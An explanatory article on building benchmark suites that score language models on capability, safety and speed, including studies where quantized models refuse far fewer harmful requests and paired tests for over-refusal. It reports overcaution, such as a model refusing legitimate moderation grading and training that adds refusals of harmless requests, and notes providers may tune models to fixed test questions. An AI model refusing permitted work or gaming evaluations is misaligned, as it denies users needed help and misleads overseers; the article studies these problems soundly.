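# Designing benchmark suites that score deployed language models on capability, safety and performance

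## The three axes and how suites came to total them

A benchmark suite for a language model is a fixed set of tests, with rules for running them, scoring them and reporting the results. Once a company has deployed a model, by putting it into a product or selling access to it over the internet, people other than its makers need to know how good it is. They mostly ask whether it can do the work (capability), whether it will avoid doing harm (safety), and how fast and cheaply it runs (performance). A suite can score a model on all three, and its designers can then add the scores into a single total and rank models by it. Much of the difficulty lies in adding the scores, because a model with a serious weakness in one respect can still earn a good total.

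### The terms

A benchmark is smaller than a suite. *DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025), which proposes judging models by the setting they will work in, adopts an older definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, which researchers take to represent some task or ability and share to compare methods. MMLU, a collection of questions on 57 subjects, is a benchmark. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number, and one benchmark can have several. For example, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports the share of exactly correct answers (0.571), the gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate (0.221), and the running time (0.147) from a single run on MMLU's anatomy questions.

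An axis is one of the three broad things a suite can score.

Capability is how well a model does tasks such as writing code, answering science questions or doing office work. For example, the share of programming problems a model solves is a capability score.

Safety is how reliably a model avoids harmful outputs and actions while still helping with harmless requests. One safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless, so testers also ask harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a Docker process (stop a program), and count refusals as errors.

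Performance is the speed, throughput and cost of the running system. One performance score is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the system generates per second.

Much of the literature uses "performance" to mean accuracy. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking of models by "performance and safety", where performance means what the paper's subtitle calls capability. Microsoft's guide to the benchmarks in its Foundry model catalogue uses the word for response time and throughput, but the catalogue's comparison screen has a "Performance benchmarks" tab that shows quality and safety scores alongside throughput. From here on, performance means speed, throughput and cost, and accuracy counts as part of capability.

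A composite score is one number that a designer computes from the scores on several axes. The usual recipe is a weighted average: multiply each score by its weight, the factor that fixes how much it counts, and add up. If the weights sum to one, then

composite = (capability weight × capability) + (safety weight × safety) + (performance weight × performance).

As an example, four invented systems have scores from 0 to 100. Higher is always better, so a high performance score means a system is fast and cheap to run.

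| System | Capability | Safety | Performance | Total, equal weights | Total, capability counts double | Total, safety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| C | 65 | 85 | 60 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

With equal weights, A, B and C tie. A wins if capability counts double (weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter), and C wins if safety does. The weights also set an exchange rate between axes. When capability counts double, one extra point of capability offsets a loss of two points of safety, whether or not anyone would accept that trade if asked directly.

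System D loses under every weighting in the table and would lose under any other, because B beats it on all three axes. A system is on the Pareto front if no other system beats it on at least one axis while at least equaling it on the rest. Here, A, B and C are on the front. A buyer can rule out D without deciding how much safety is worth relative to speed, but has to decide that to choose among the other three.

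### From one average to a table of scores

Suites began averaging scores when they measured only capability. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine tests of English sentence understanding, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, and whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to encourage systems that could carry knowledge from one task to another. Their public leaderboard showed the score on each task but ranked systems by the plain average of the nine. Where a task had two metrics, the team averaged those first.

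Their own results show how much such an average can leave out. A simple neural network trained on each task separately and InferSent, an existing tool for turning sentences into lists of numbers, both averaged 63.9. On grammaticality, where blind guessing scores zero, the network scored 15.7 and InferSent scored 4.5. InferSent led by about eleven points on judging how similar two sentences are. On one of the nine tasks, resolving pronouns, no system did better than always giving the most common answer, so the team entered 65.1 for all of them. That ninth of each average therefore did not help show which system was better.

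The average still became widely used. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), language researchers came to treat GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE as a general marker of progress. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) presented GLUE's "single-number metric" as a summary of progress across diverse tasks. They built the harder successor because systems had outperformed non-expert humans on GLUE little more than a year after its launch.

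*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes the objection to leaderboards that matters most for a three-axis suite. It uses the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to compare what moves a model up a leaderboard with what makes it useful to the person who has to run it. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy gives no weight to the memory and energy a model uses or the time its users wait, so the top-ranked model can be worthless to someone who lacks the resources to run it.

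Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that leaderboards fail to reward efficiency. Suppose a crude method scores 78% on some task, a better one 81%, and a very large model 92%. Many people would want a small, fast model that scored 85%, but it would not take first place, so the ranking gives nobody a reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people built efficient models anyway, without encouragement from the leaderboards. DistilBERT, a cut-down version of Google's BERT model, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of the original's language understanding. They make the same argument about fairness between groups of people and robustness to unusual inputs, which users value but which did not affect the rankings.

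Because no ranking can suit all users, they proposed that leaderboards require submitters to report figures such as model size, response time and energy use, and let each user set the weights and re-rank the models. They also wanted users to be able to filter out any model that missed a requirement, which is different from giving the requirement a weight.

Ethayarajh then helped to build such a leaderboard. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, ran every submitted model on the same hardware and combined accuracy, throughput, memory use, fairness and robustness into one "Dynascore". By default, accuracy had half the weight and the other four an eighth each. They rejected equal weights because these would favour degenerate models, such as one that is fast and small because it always gives the same answer. Users could change the weights and see how the ranking changed. On sentiment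 analysis of reviews, FastText, an older, lightweight method, ranked last of seven models under the default weights. When the team shifted weight to throughput and memory, it rose to third, above the much heavier T5, although its accuracy was 53 against T5's 73.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, published a suite in 2022 with no total score. They listed what people want from an AI system, using the topics that AI conferences invite papers on. They kept only what they could measure without access to a model's workings, which left seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its success rate), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They applied these to 16 core scenarios. A scenario is a use of the model, such as answering questions about stories in English, and is defined by its task, kind of text and language.

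Each model gets a table of 112 cells instead of a single score. The team could fill 98 of them. Most of the others do not apply. For example, a model that only picks an option in a multiple-choice test writes no text to rate for toxicity. Earlier benchmarks had mostly left toxicity to special datasets. Liang and colleagues also measured it in the text that models wrote while summarising news or answering questions, because they thought testers should measure every quality in the settings where people will use the model. Their tests of 30 models raised the average share of core scenarios on which a model had published results from 17.9% to 96.0%.

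"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) reported two findings relevant to any three-axis suite. First, it found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency across its 30 models. In each scenario, only some models were on the Pareto front for the two, so buyers could rule out many models without weighing accuracy against efficiency. Second, toxicity was low for nearly all models in the core scenarios but much higher when the prompts were themselves toxic. A safety score based only on everyday use would hardly have separated the models, and HELM also included tests for particular harms.

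Liang and colleagues gave no total because one model almost never beats another on every metric in every scenario. Someone has to judge which differences matter before calling either model better, and they doubted that any one way of combining the scores could reflect everybody's values. They still saw a use for single numbers, which they compared to gross domestic product and calorie counts as crude but useful, and they admitted that a table of this size could overwhelm its readers.

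Later suites combine the axes to different degrees. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, a 2024 offshoot of the same project, average five safety benchmarks into a score between 0 and 1 and warn that a high score cannot certify a model as safe. Li and colleagues combine two axes, scoring each model by its distance from perfect marks on both safety and capability, but they leave out speed and cost. Microsoft ranks the models in its catalogue separately on quality, safety, throughput and estimated cost. It added safety last, which Liu (2025) announced in June 2025 in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*.

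### Why people want one number, and what they give up

The most obvious reason to total the axes is to help buyers choose a model. Shrivastava observes that benchmark results are often the main thing people consider when deciding whether to deploy a model and which one. Microsoft's catalogue has charts that plot quality against one other measure, with the best models towards the top right corner. These work well for two measures, but with three or more the buyer has to compare several charts, and a model that looks good in one may look poor in another. A total gives the buyer a single score to compare instead. A purchasing department can also fix the formula before it sees any bids and defend the outcome afterwards.

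Publicity is another reason suites report totals. Developers report record scores to win users, as Shrivastava also notes, and a record requires a single scale. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that Microsoft's DeBERTa model had reached an average of 90.3 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people. The report cautions that this did not put the model ahead of people on every task, but a headline about the half-point lead can easily omit that caution.

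A reader who sees only the total can't tell where a system is weak. Systems A, B and C in the table above all score 70, and only the separate columns show that A scored 50 on safety. In GLUE, a high score on one task could also make up for a low score on another, but every task measured capability, and a system that was poor at grammaticality but good at sentence similarity did little harm. Compensation across axes is more serious, because a faster reply doesn't make up for giving someone dangerous instructions.

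A reader who relies on the total also adopts someone else's weighting of the three axes, often without noticing. Programmers of online games, an example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, care about delay more than most people do, and a company that wants to run a model on a phone has good reason to prioritize efficiency. Both could use the three scores to calculate a total that fits their own needs, but neither could recover the scores from a total alone. Publishing a total alongside the separate scores therefore does readers very little harm, while publishing it in their place hides most of what the testing found.

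### The order of the decisions

A team building a suite over all three axes has to make its decisions roughly in order, because each one limits the next. It first decides whether the three belong in one suite at all. If they do, it picks the tests for each axis and then fixes the configuration, which is the exact system under test, including the model version, instructions, filters, settings and provider. The tests produce raw results in different units, such as percentages, seconds and dollars, so the team has to convert them to a common scale before it can assign meaningful weights, which set how much a point on each axis is worth. It then chooses a formula to combine the scores, of which a weighted average is only the most familiar. The team also has to set gates, the minimum standards that a system must meet on an axis whatever its other scores. Last, it checks whether the ranking holds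 under reasonable changes to all these choices, and decides what to publish with the ranking.

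## The case for measuring the three axes together, and the case against

Four arguments favour testing capability, safety and performance in a single suite rather than in separate projects. Changing a system to improve one axis can damage another without anyone noticing. Safety measures can reduce capability and add time and expense. Public rankings may influence what developers work on. Developers also publish fewer safety results than capability results. There is good evidence that making a system cheaper to run can damage safety and that comparable safety results are scarce. The evidence is weaker on how much safety measures reduce capability or add time and expense, and on whether rankings change anyone's behaviour.

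### Compressed models that refuse less

The clearest evidence concerns quantization, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. Quantization rounds them so that each takes 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, but only about 3.5 at 4 bits, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. The quantized model often generates text faster too, because the computer fetches less data from memory for each token. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding changes almost every weight a little.

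People who quantize a model often check first whether its output is still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check can stand in for a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and precision from six small open models, including six baselines at or near full precision. Every combination went through the same quality tests, which compared its output with reference texts and rated its coherence, and the same safety tests, which covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

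In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality rose or stayed within two points of the baseline. Quality rose in five of the nine, stayed level in one and fell by less than 1.5 points in three.

| Model | Compression | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal of harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
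| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

AWQ and GPTQ are methods of compressing a model's weights, here to 4 bits. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are roughly 3-bit and 2-bit settings of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers.

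In the first row of the table, the quality score of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, rose by 8.27 points after compression with AWQ. A team that tested quality first would have approved the compressed model and might have skipped the safety tests. Yet for every 100 harmful requests, it refused about 62 fewer than the original. The quality measure, BERTScore, rates how closely a text resembles a reference text in meaning, so it does not measure whether the model should have answered a dangerous question.

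For the models in Kadadekar's data, a team cannot correct for this by learning how safety usually moves with quality. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, moved together in three models and in opposite directions in three others.

Milder compression did much less damage. None of the nine cases came from the GGUF settings of 4 bits or more, and at the 5-bit setting the refusal rate, as judged by a language model, never changed by more than 2.73 points. Seven of the nine cases came from the only eleven combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ.

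The study tested only models up to the 7B class, used only single questions and answers in English, and relied on language models to judge the safety of the replies. The size of the fall depends on how one counts refusals. By the language-model judge's count, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, smaller than the worst figures in the table but still alarming. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and its labels left all nine cases in the danger category.

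Other studies have found similar damage with different tests. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. The questions never included enough information to answer them, so the right reply was always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions. Of the questions on which a model never picked the stereotyped answer at full precision, 2.2% to 5.6% received at least one stereotyped answer at 4 bits, and 6% to 21% did at 3 bits.

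Perplexity, the usual check, would also have been a poor guide here. It measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, and at 4 bits it rose by 2.8% in Mistral 7B and by 10.5% in Phi-3.5-mini. Yet Mistral gave new stereotyped answers on more questions (5.6% against 3.4%). Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the models answered with some randomness. Compression also made the models less consistent on questions where they had always given the stereotyped answer. Even so, the share of stereotyped answers over all questions rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits.

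Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared several compressed versions of Qwen3-4B. At 4 bits, the model followed clear instructions almost as well as before (82.3% against 83.3%), but it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%, and 19% of unsafe requests, up from 14.7%. Each test used 300 prompts and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the rise in unsafe compliance could easily be chance, but the 11-point rise in deception probably is not. When compressed with AWQ, the same model complied with slightly fewer unsafe requests than the original and became worse at following instructions. The direction of the change depends on the compression method, which is one more reason to test the exact version a company means to deploy.

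Compressing a model can make it less safe, but this damage is not inevitable. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with a method that retrains the model as it compresses, using harmless example conversations. The share of harmful instructions that the model carried out rose from 0.3% to 16.9%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose slightly from 6.65 to 6.71, although it lost about five points on another test of usefulness. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to compression methods that try to preserve usefulness and often neglect safety. They then restored most of the lost safety by adjusting a selected part of the weights, but developers need to run a safety test first to know that such a repair is needed.

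All four studies used models in the 7B class or smaller, so they provide little evidence about how compression affects the much larger models that leading companies sell. A company that quantizes one of those larger models would have to test it.

### What safety measures cost

Safeguards can also affect capability and performance. A filter that reads every prompt and reply takes time and costs money to run. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can teach it to refuse harmless ones too. If a team measures safety with a filter on and speed with it off, both numbers will be accurate, but nobody can buy a system that achieves both.

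It is hard to say how much these measures reduce capability or performance in current language models, because published figures are scarce. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. The experiments it describes mostly concern neighbouring properties such as privacy and fairness. In one, by Wasif and colleagues in 2025, several institutions trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans without exchanging the scans. Adding noise to protect patients' privacy lowered the model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Two methods that used encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times the computing power. The designers could give up either capability or performance to protect privacy, and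 a test of only one of those axes would have missed the drawback of one of the options.

The same survey describes a 2024 comparison of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues. GPT-4 led on accuracy and on robustness to altered inputs, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on toxicity, so a ranking on one axis can't replace a ranking on another. Because the models differ in size, data and much else, these results don't show that safety training held Llama back.

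An older result from Kaiyom and colleagues comes closer to showing how caution can make a model less useful. They needed language models to grade other models' replies for harmfulness, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come first in their own safety ranking. On one set of especially harmful replies, it completed only 72.8% of the grading, mainly because of refusals, while GPT-4o graded all of them. Content moderation is legitimate work, and a buyer who chose a moderation model by the safety ranking alone would have chosen badly. Kaiyom and colleagues picked the set that had caused the most failures, so the figure describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

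These examples justify measuring any loss of speed or capability that comes from making a model safer. They do not show that safer models must in general be slower or less capable, and a designer should not build that assumption into a suite.

### Whether rankings steer developers

Li and colleagues, who rank models on safety and capability together, claim that leaderboards steer the development of language models. They blame existing leaderboards for models, particularly open ones, that do well on capability tests but badly on safety. If developers compete for rank, a ranking that includes safety should make them work on safety.

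This is plausible, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the same reasoning when they complain that accuracy leaderboards gave nobody a reason to build efficient models. But Li and colleagues give no example of a developer who changed a model because of a joint ranking. Stanford HAI reports that scores on Kaiyom and colleagues' safety suite have risen, with most models from 2024 and 2025 scoring between 0.90 and 0.98 and models from 2023 generally scoring lower. Competition for rank could have caused the rise, but so could customers, regulators or better training methods.

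The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another public index, has a less encouraging history. It grades AI companies on how much they disclose. According to Stanford HAI, the average grade rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These figures don't show why the average rose or fell, but publishing the grades evidently wasn't enough to keep it from falling.

If rankings do influence developers, they may lead them to improve test scores rather than the quality the test is meant to measure. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to models already in use, warns that providers may optimise for a fixed set of test questions while their models get worse outside it. Rotating the questions reduces this problem but does not remove it. Influence on developers is therefore a possible benefit of a joint suite but a weak reason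 for building one, and the better reason is to inform the people who choose between systems.

### The gap in published safety results

Buyers have less information about models' safety than about their capability. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported on nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for capability, but only five for safety and related qualities. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large had one each. A buyer could not have compared any two of the models across the second set of benchmarks.

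The gap already existed in March 2024. By then, according to a survey cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used in evaluations of the most advanced models. Safety tests were plentiful and still are, but developers have not settled on the same ones, whereas they largely have for capability.

Leading developers do test their models for safety. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare new versions with old ones. Stanford HAI notes that the leading laboratories run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely report the outcome on common benchmarks. Readers therefore can't compare results across companies. None of the nine companies lets outsiders confirm that its published results describe the system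 now on sale.

Open models have a similar problem. Their developers describe them in model cards, which accompany the download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open models most downloaded in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had some safety information, but this was often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how the model had been tested. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that model cards were weakest on safety-critical matters such as resistance to jailbreaks. Developers also organised the cards so differently that information about evaluation appeared under 52 headings.

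Outsiders already fill part of the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined reports on matters such as bias and found that 211 of the 248 sources published after a model's release came entirely from third parties. A joint suite would make that work more regular. When one team runs every test on every model, as Liang and colleagues did, no developer can leave out a result. Contracts may get in the way, however. Of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall examined, six have terms of service that forbid either benchmarking or competitive uses, in language broad enough to cover benchmarking.

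### Whether a model can have a safety score

The most fundamental objection to scoring models on safety is that safety may not be a property of the model alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that it depends on the setting in which people use the model. If so, a safety score listed for a model alone overstates what the benchmark measured.

Some prompts in common safety tests don't give the model enough information to judge whether an answer would do harm. One prompt in HarmBench, as Kaiyom and colleagues describe it, asks for an email persuading a named person to click on a link, and the benchmark treats refusal as the safe response. A fraudster would want that email, but so would a charity with a newsletter. In XSTest, someone who has lost the keys to a truck asks for help starting it, and the benchmark classes the request as harmful. Whether an answer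 would do harm depends on who owns the truck, which the model can't tell from the prompt.

The software around a model also affects how it behaves. Microsoft's cloud service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own service for developers does not have them. The same model therefore behaves differently depending on where a customer buys it. In July 2025, xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok, and users were soon sharing examples of it producing antisemitic abuse and praising Hitler. Stanford HAI lists the episode among the year's incidents.

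The objection is right that safety results depend on the conditions of use, but a suite can still include them. Speed also depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the system, and accuracy depends on the task. Testers should state the conditions for all three, which for safety means naming the filters, the instructions and the kind of user they had in mind.

The quantization studies also show that safety tests partly measure a property of the model itself. Kadadekar changed only the weights and kept the prompts and generation settings fixed, so those can't explain the 62-point fall in refusals. Refusal rates can show that one system refuses more harmful requests than another under the same conditions but, by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, not how much harm either will do in the world.

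Some kinds of safety results carry over to other settings better than others. Stanford HAI observes that a fairness measure suited to a hiring tool may make no sense in a hospital, whereas refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks apply more uniformly. A general suite can therefore test refusal and jailbreak resistance more reliably than fairness. To test fairness, the designer needs to choose a setting first and should expect other settings to require different tests.

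### Leaving each axis to specialists

Even people who accept safety scores may prefer to leave them to specialists, because safety testing takes skills that a team used to timing servers is unlikely to have. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated jailbreaks to the HarmBench prompts, scores fell by about a quarter on average, and one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0.633 to 0.281. A generalist who ran only the plain prompts would have missed that drop.

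Specialists can also assess more than a general suite is likely to cover. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including two image generators, and combines ordinary benchmarks with jailbreaks, tests in 18 languages and checks against regulations. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts grade the safety practices of AI companies, which no automated test of a model could do.

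Specialist depth does not require separate projects, though. Li and colleagues drew on 57 safety datasets for a leaderboard that also ranks capability. The tests for all three axes must use the same configuration of the model. Suppose one laboratory measures a model's capability at full precision, a second tests its safety at full precision, and a third times a 4-bit version because that is what customers will run. Even if all three do excellent work, their combined results describe a system with the safety of one version and the speed of another. Kadadekar could find the nine dangerous cases only because the quality and safety tests ran on the same compressed models.

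Combining separately measured results afterwards works badly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compiled a table of capability, safety and disclosure from existing sources. Of its 70 basic entries, 13 were estimates and the rest came from tests with differing procedures. Some entries also did not refer to fixed versions of the models. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from the table about how capability and safety are related.

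A fairer complaint is that testing all three axes takes too much work, since a company may have dozens of versions and must run every added test on each. Kadadekar proposes a quick first screen for compressed models. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, and models that had become dangerous tended to lose them, so a tester can compare the openings before and after compression. Of 45 compressed versions, this screen cleared 23 as low-risk and flagged all nine dangerous versions for full testing, along with a tenth that narrowly missed the definition of dangerous. Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45 versions, so it would need recalibrating elsewhere. It can help a team decide what to test first, but it can't show that a version is safe.

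### Measuring together without adding together

The remaining objection is that a joint suite could make people more willing to trade safety away. Once safety and speed scores appear side by side, somebody will ask how much safety the company could give up for a faster product.

A weighted total automatically lets gains on one axis offset losses on another. Mistral 7B lost 12.27 points of refusal and 0.26 points of quality under GPTQ. If a suite used refusal and quality as its safety and capability scores and weighted all three axes equally, a 12.53-point gain in performance would cancel both losses, and improving performance is the purpose of quantizing a model.

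Separate testing would not have prevented the trade. A team that checked only the quality and speed of its compressed Llama 3.2 1B would have lost most of 100 points of refusal without knowing it. The objection is therefore a good argument against adding the axes together, but not against measuring them together.

Several organisations already measure both capability and safety without combining the results into one score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tests leading models itself and publishes separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Its risk score averages six tests of dangerous behaviour, so a model can't improve that score by being good at mathematics. Microsoft also publishes separate rankings. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends this approach, arguing that capability, robustness and disclosure should be "reported as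 separate evidence layers".

Reporting scores in separate columns doesn't stop people from knowingly making a bad trade-off. A company under pressure to cut costs could see that refusals had fallen by 12 points and release the model anyway. Kadadekar advises treating the quality check and the safety check as parallel requirements, so that a compressed model has to pass both.

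## Choosing the tests for each axis

Separate scores for capability, safety and performance are useful only if each axis measures something different and its tests can distinguish between systems. Capability tests distinguish less well between models as the models improve. A model that refuses everything can get top marks on some safety tests, and the usual speed and price figures are a poor guide to how long a job takes or what it costs.

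### Capability tests that still separate models

A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, so that chance and faulty questions account for most of the remaining differences. The tests in use change quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now classes MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, though developers were still quoting all three in 2025. A designer who picks tests because many papers cite them will therefore tend to pick old ones. Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. A test that no longer separates the largest models may still be useful for choosing among those small enough to fit on a phone.

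A good test also resembles the work the buyer wants the model to do. Many programming tests check only whether the code runs correctly, but a project's maintainers may reject working code that is hard to read or breaks the project's conventions. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, grades a model's change by whether the maintainers would accept it.

The scoring rule should suit the work as well. For its Decision Index, a separate ranking for "decision models", Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote a test with 1,500 documents such as receipts, invoices and résumés. A model gets credit for a document only if all 15 of its answers are right. This rule widens small gaps in accuracy. If errors fall at random, a model that gets 99% of single answers right would complete about 86% of documents without a mistake, while one that gets 95% right would complete only about 46%.

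The third requirement is that some questions stay private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites 2024 work by Haimes and colleagues, who replaced public test questions with new, unpublished ones and found that the public scores had overstated the models' ability. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors or judge whether the questions resemble their own work, so a suite should also include some public ones. Private questions also don't stay entirely secret, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there.

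The Intelligence Index, a capability ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) updated to version 5 in October, illustrates these principles. It combines nine evaluations across office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and 60% of it now uses private questions or withheld answers. For this version, the company removed three tests and replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with a refined selection of 1,000 questions. It also removed saturated and public questions from its own test of factual knowledge and corrected faulty ones.

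Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model scored 50, and the best open model scored 46. The index leaves the top models plenty of room to improve and separates the leading developers, though a one-point lead means little.

When the tests change, a score of 58 on version 5 can't be compared with a score on version 4. Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, to track capability over time on one scale. A smaller team could get some of the same benefit by running a few systems on both the old and new tests whenever it changes them.

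### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

A test that contains only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. HarmBench is such a test in the version that Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes. A classifier judges whether each of 400 replies is safe, and a refusal always counts as safe. Three of the five benchmarks in Kaiyom and colleagues' safety suite have this weakness: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic's red-team prompts. The other two are XSTest and the bias test BBQ.

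XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the test has 450 prompts and is now saturated, as is this version of HarmBench. A new suite therefore needs harder pairs.

A good pair of requests has the same subject and similar wording, so only the potential for harm differs. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who asks a model to summarise public reports on an accident at a chemical plant. In another request, presented as a training exercise, the user asks how to cause such an accident. A model that reacts only to the topic will either refuse both requests or help with both, so it will get one wrong.

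Scale AI's benchmark, FORTRESS, has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes, and scores models separately on risk and over-refusal. The company used it to check several stages of safety training on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open NVIDIA model. The first stage reduced the risk score without adding refusals. Later stages reduced it further, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

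The table shows the combined score each stage would have received. It subtracts both of Scale AI's scores from 100, so that higher is better, and averages them with different weights. For the first stage, over-refusal is assumed to have stayed at 8.0.

| Stage of training | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Average, equal weights | Average, harmful requests count double | Average, harmless requests count double |
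|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.8 | 8.0 | 83.1 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| After the first stage | 20.8 | 8.0 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 86.6 |

The first stage was an improvement under any weighting. The later stages look worthwhile if harmful requests count double, but seem to make things worse if harmless requests count double instead. A customer-service company and a defence agency could reasonably disagree about how bad it is to refuse a harmless request, which is a good reason to publish both rates.

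Training a model to be safer doesn't always make it refuse more legitimate work. Scale AI trained a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people, such as flagging which job applicants are probably foreign-born. The test had 260 of these requests, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. The share of profiling requests that Bolt declined rose from 8% before training to 59% after, and it completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both times. Scale AI designed the training and the tests, so an outside team should repeat the measurement before a buyer relies on it.

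### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The newest public safety ranking uses paired requests throughout. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains the design. It combines five evaluations:

- FORTRESS-AA, the company's version of Scale AI's benchmark.
- CyberSecEval-AA, based on a public set of cybersecurity tests.
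- Iris Safety-AA, based on another public safety evaluation.
- OR-Bench-AA, based on a public benchmark for over-refusal.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold when a user tries to get round them.

The harmful requests concern things that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The harmless requests deal with the same types of harm. The company measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, then combines the two in an average it calls a refusal-weighted mean. Correct refusals count for more because the harms are so serious.

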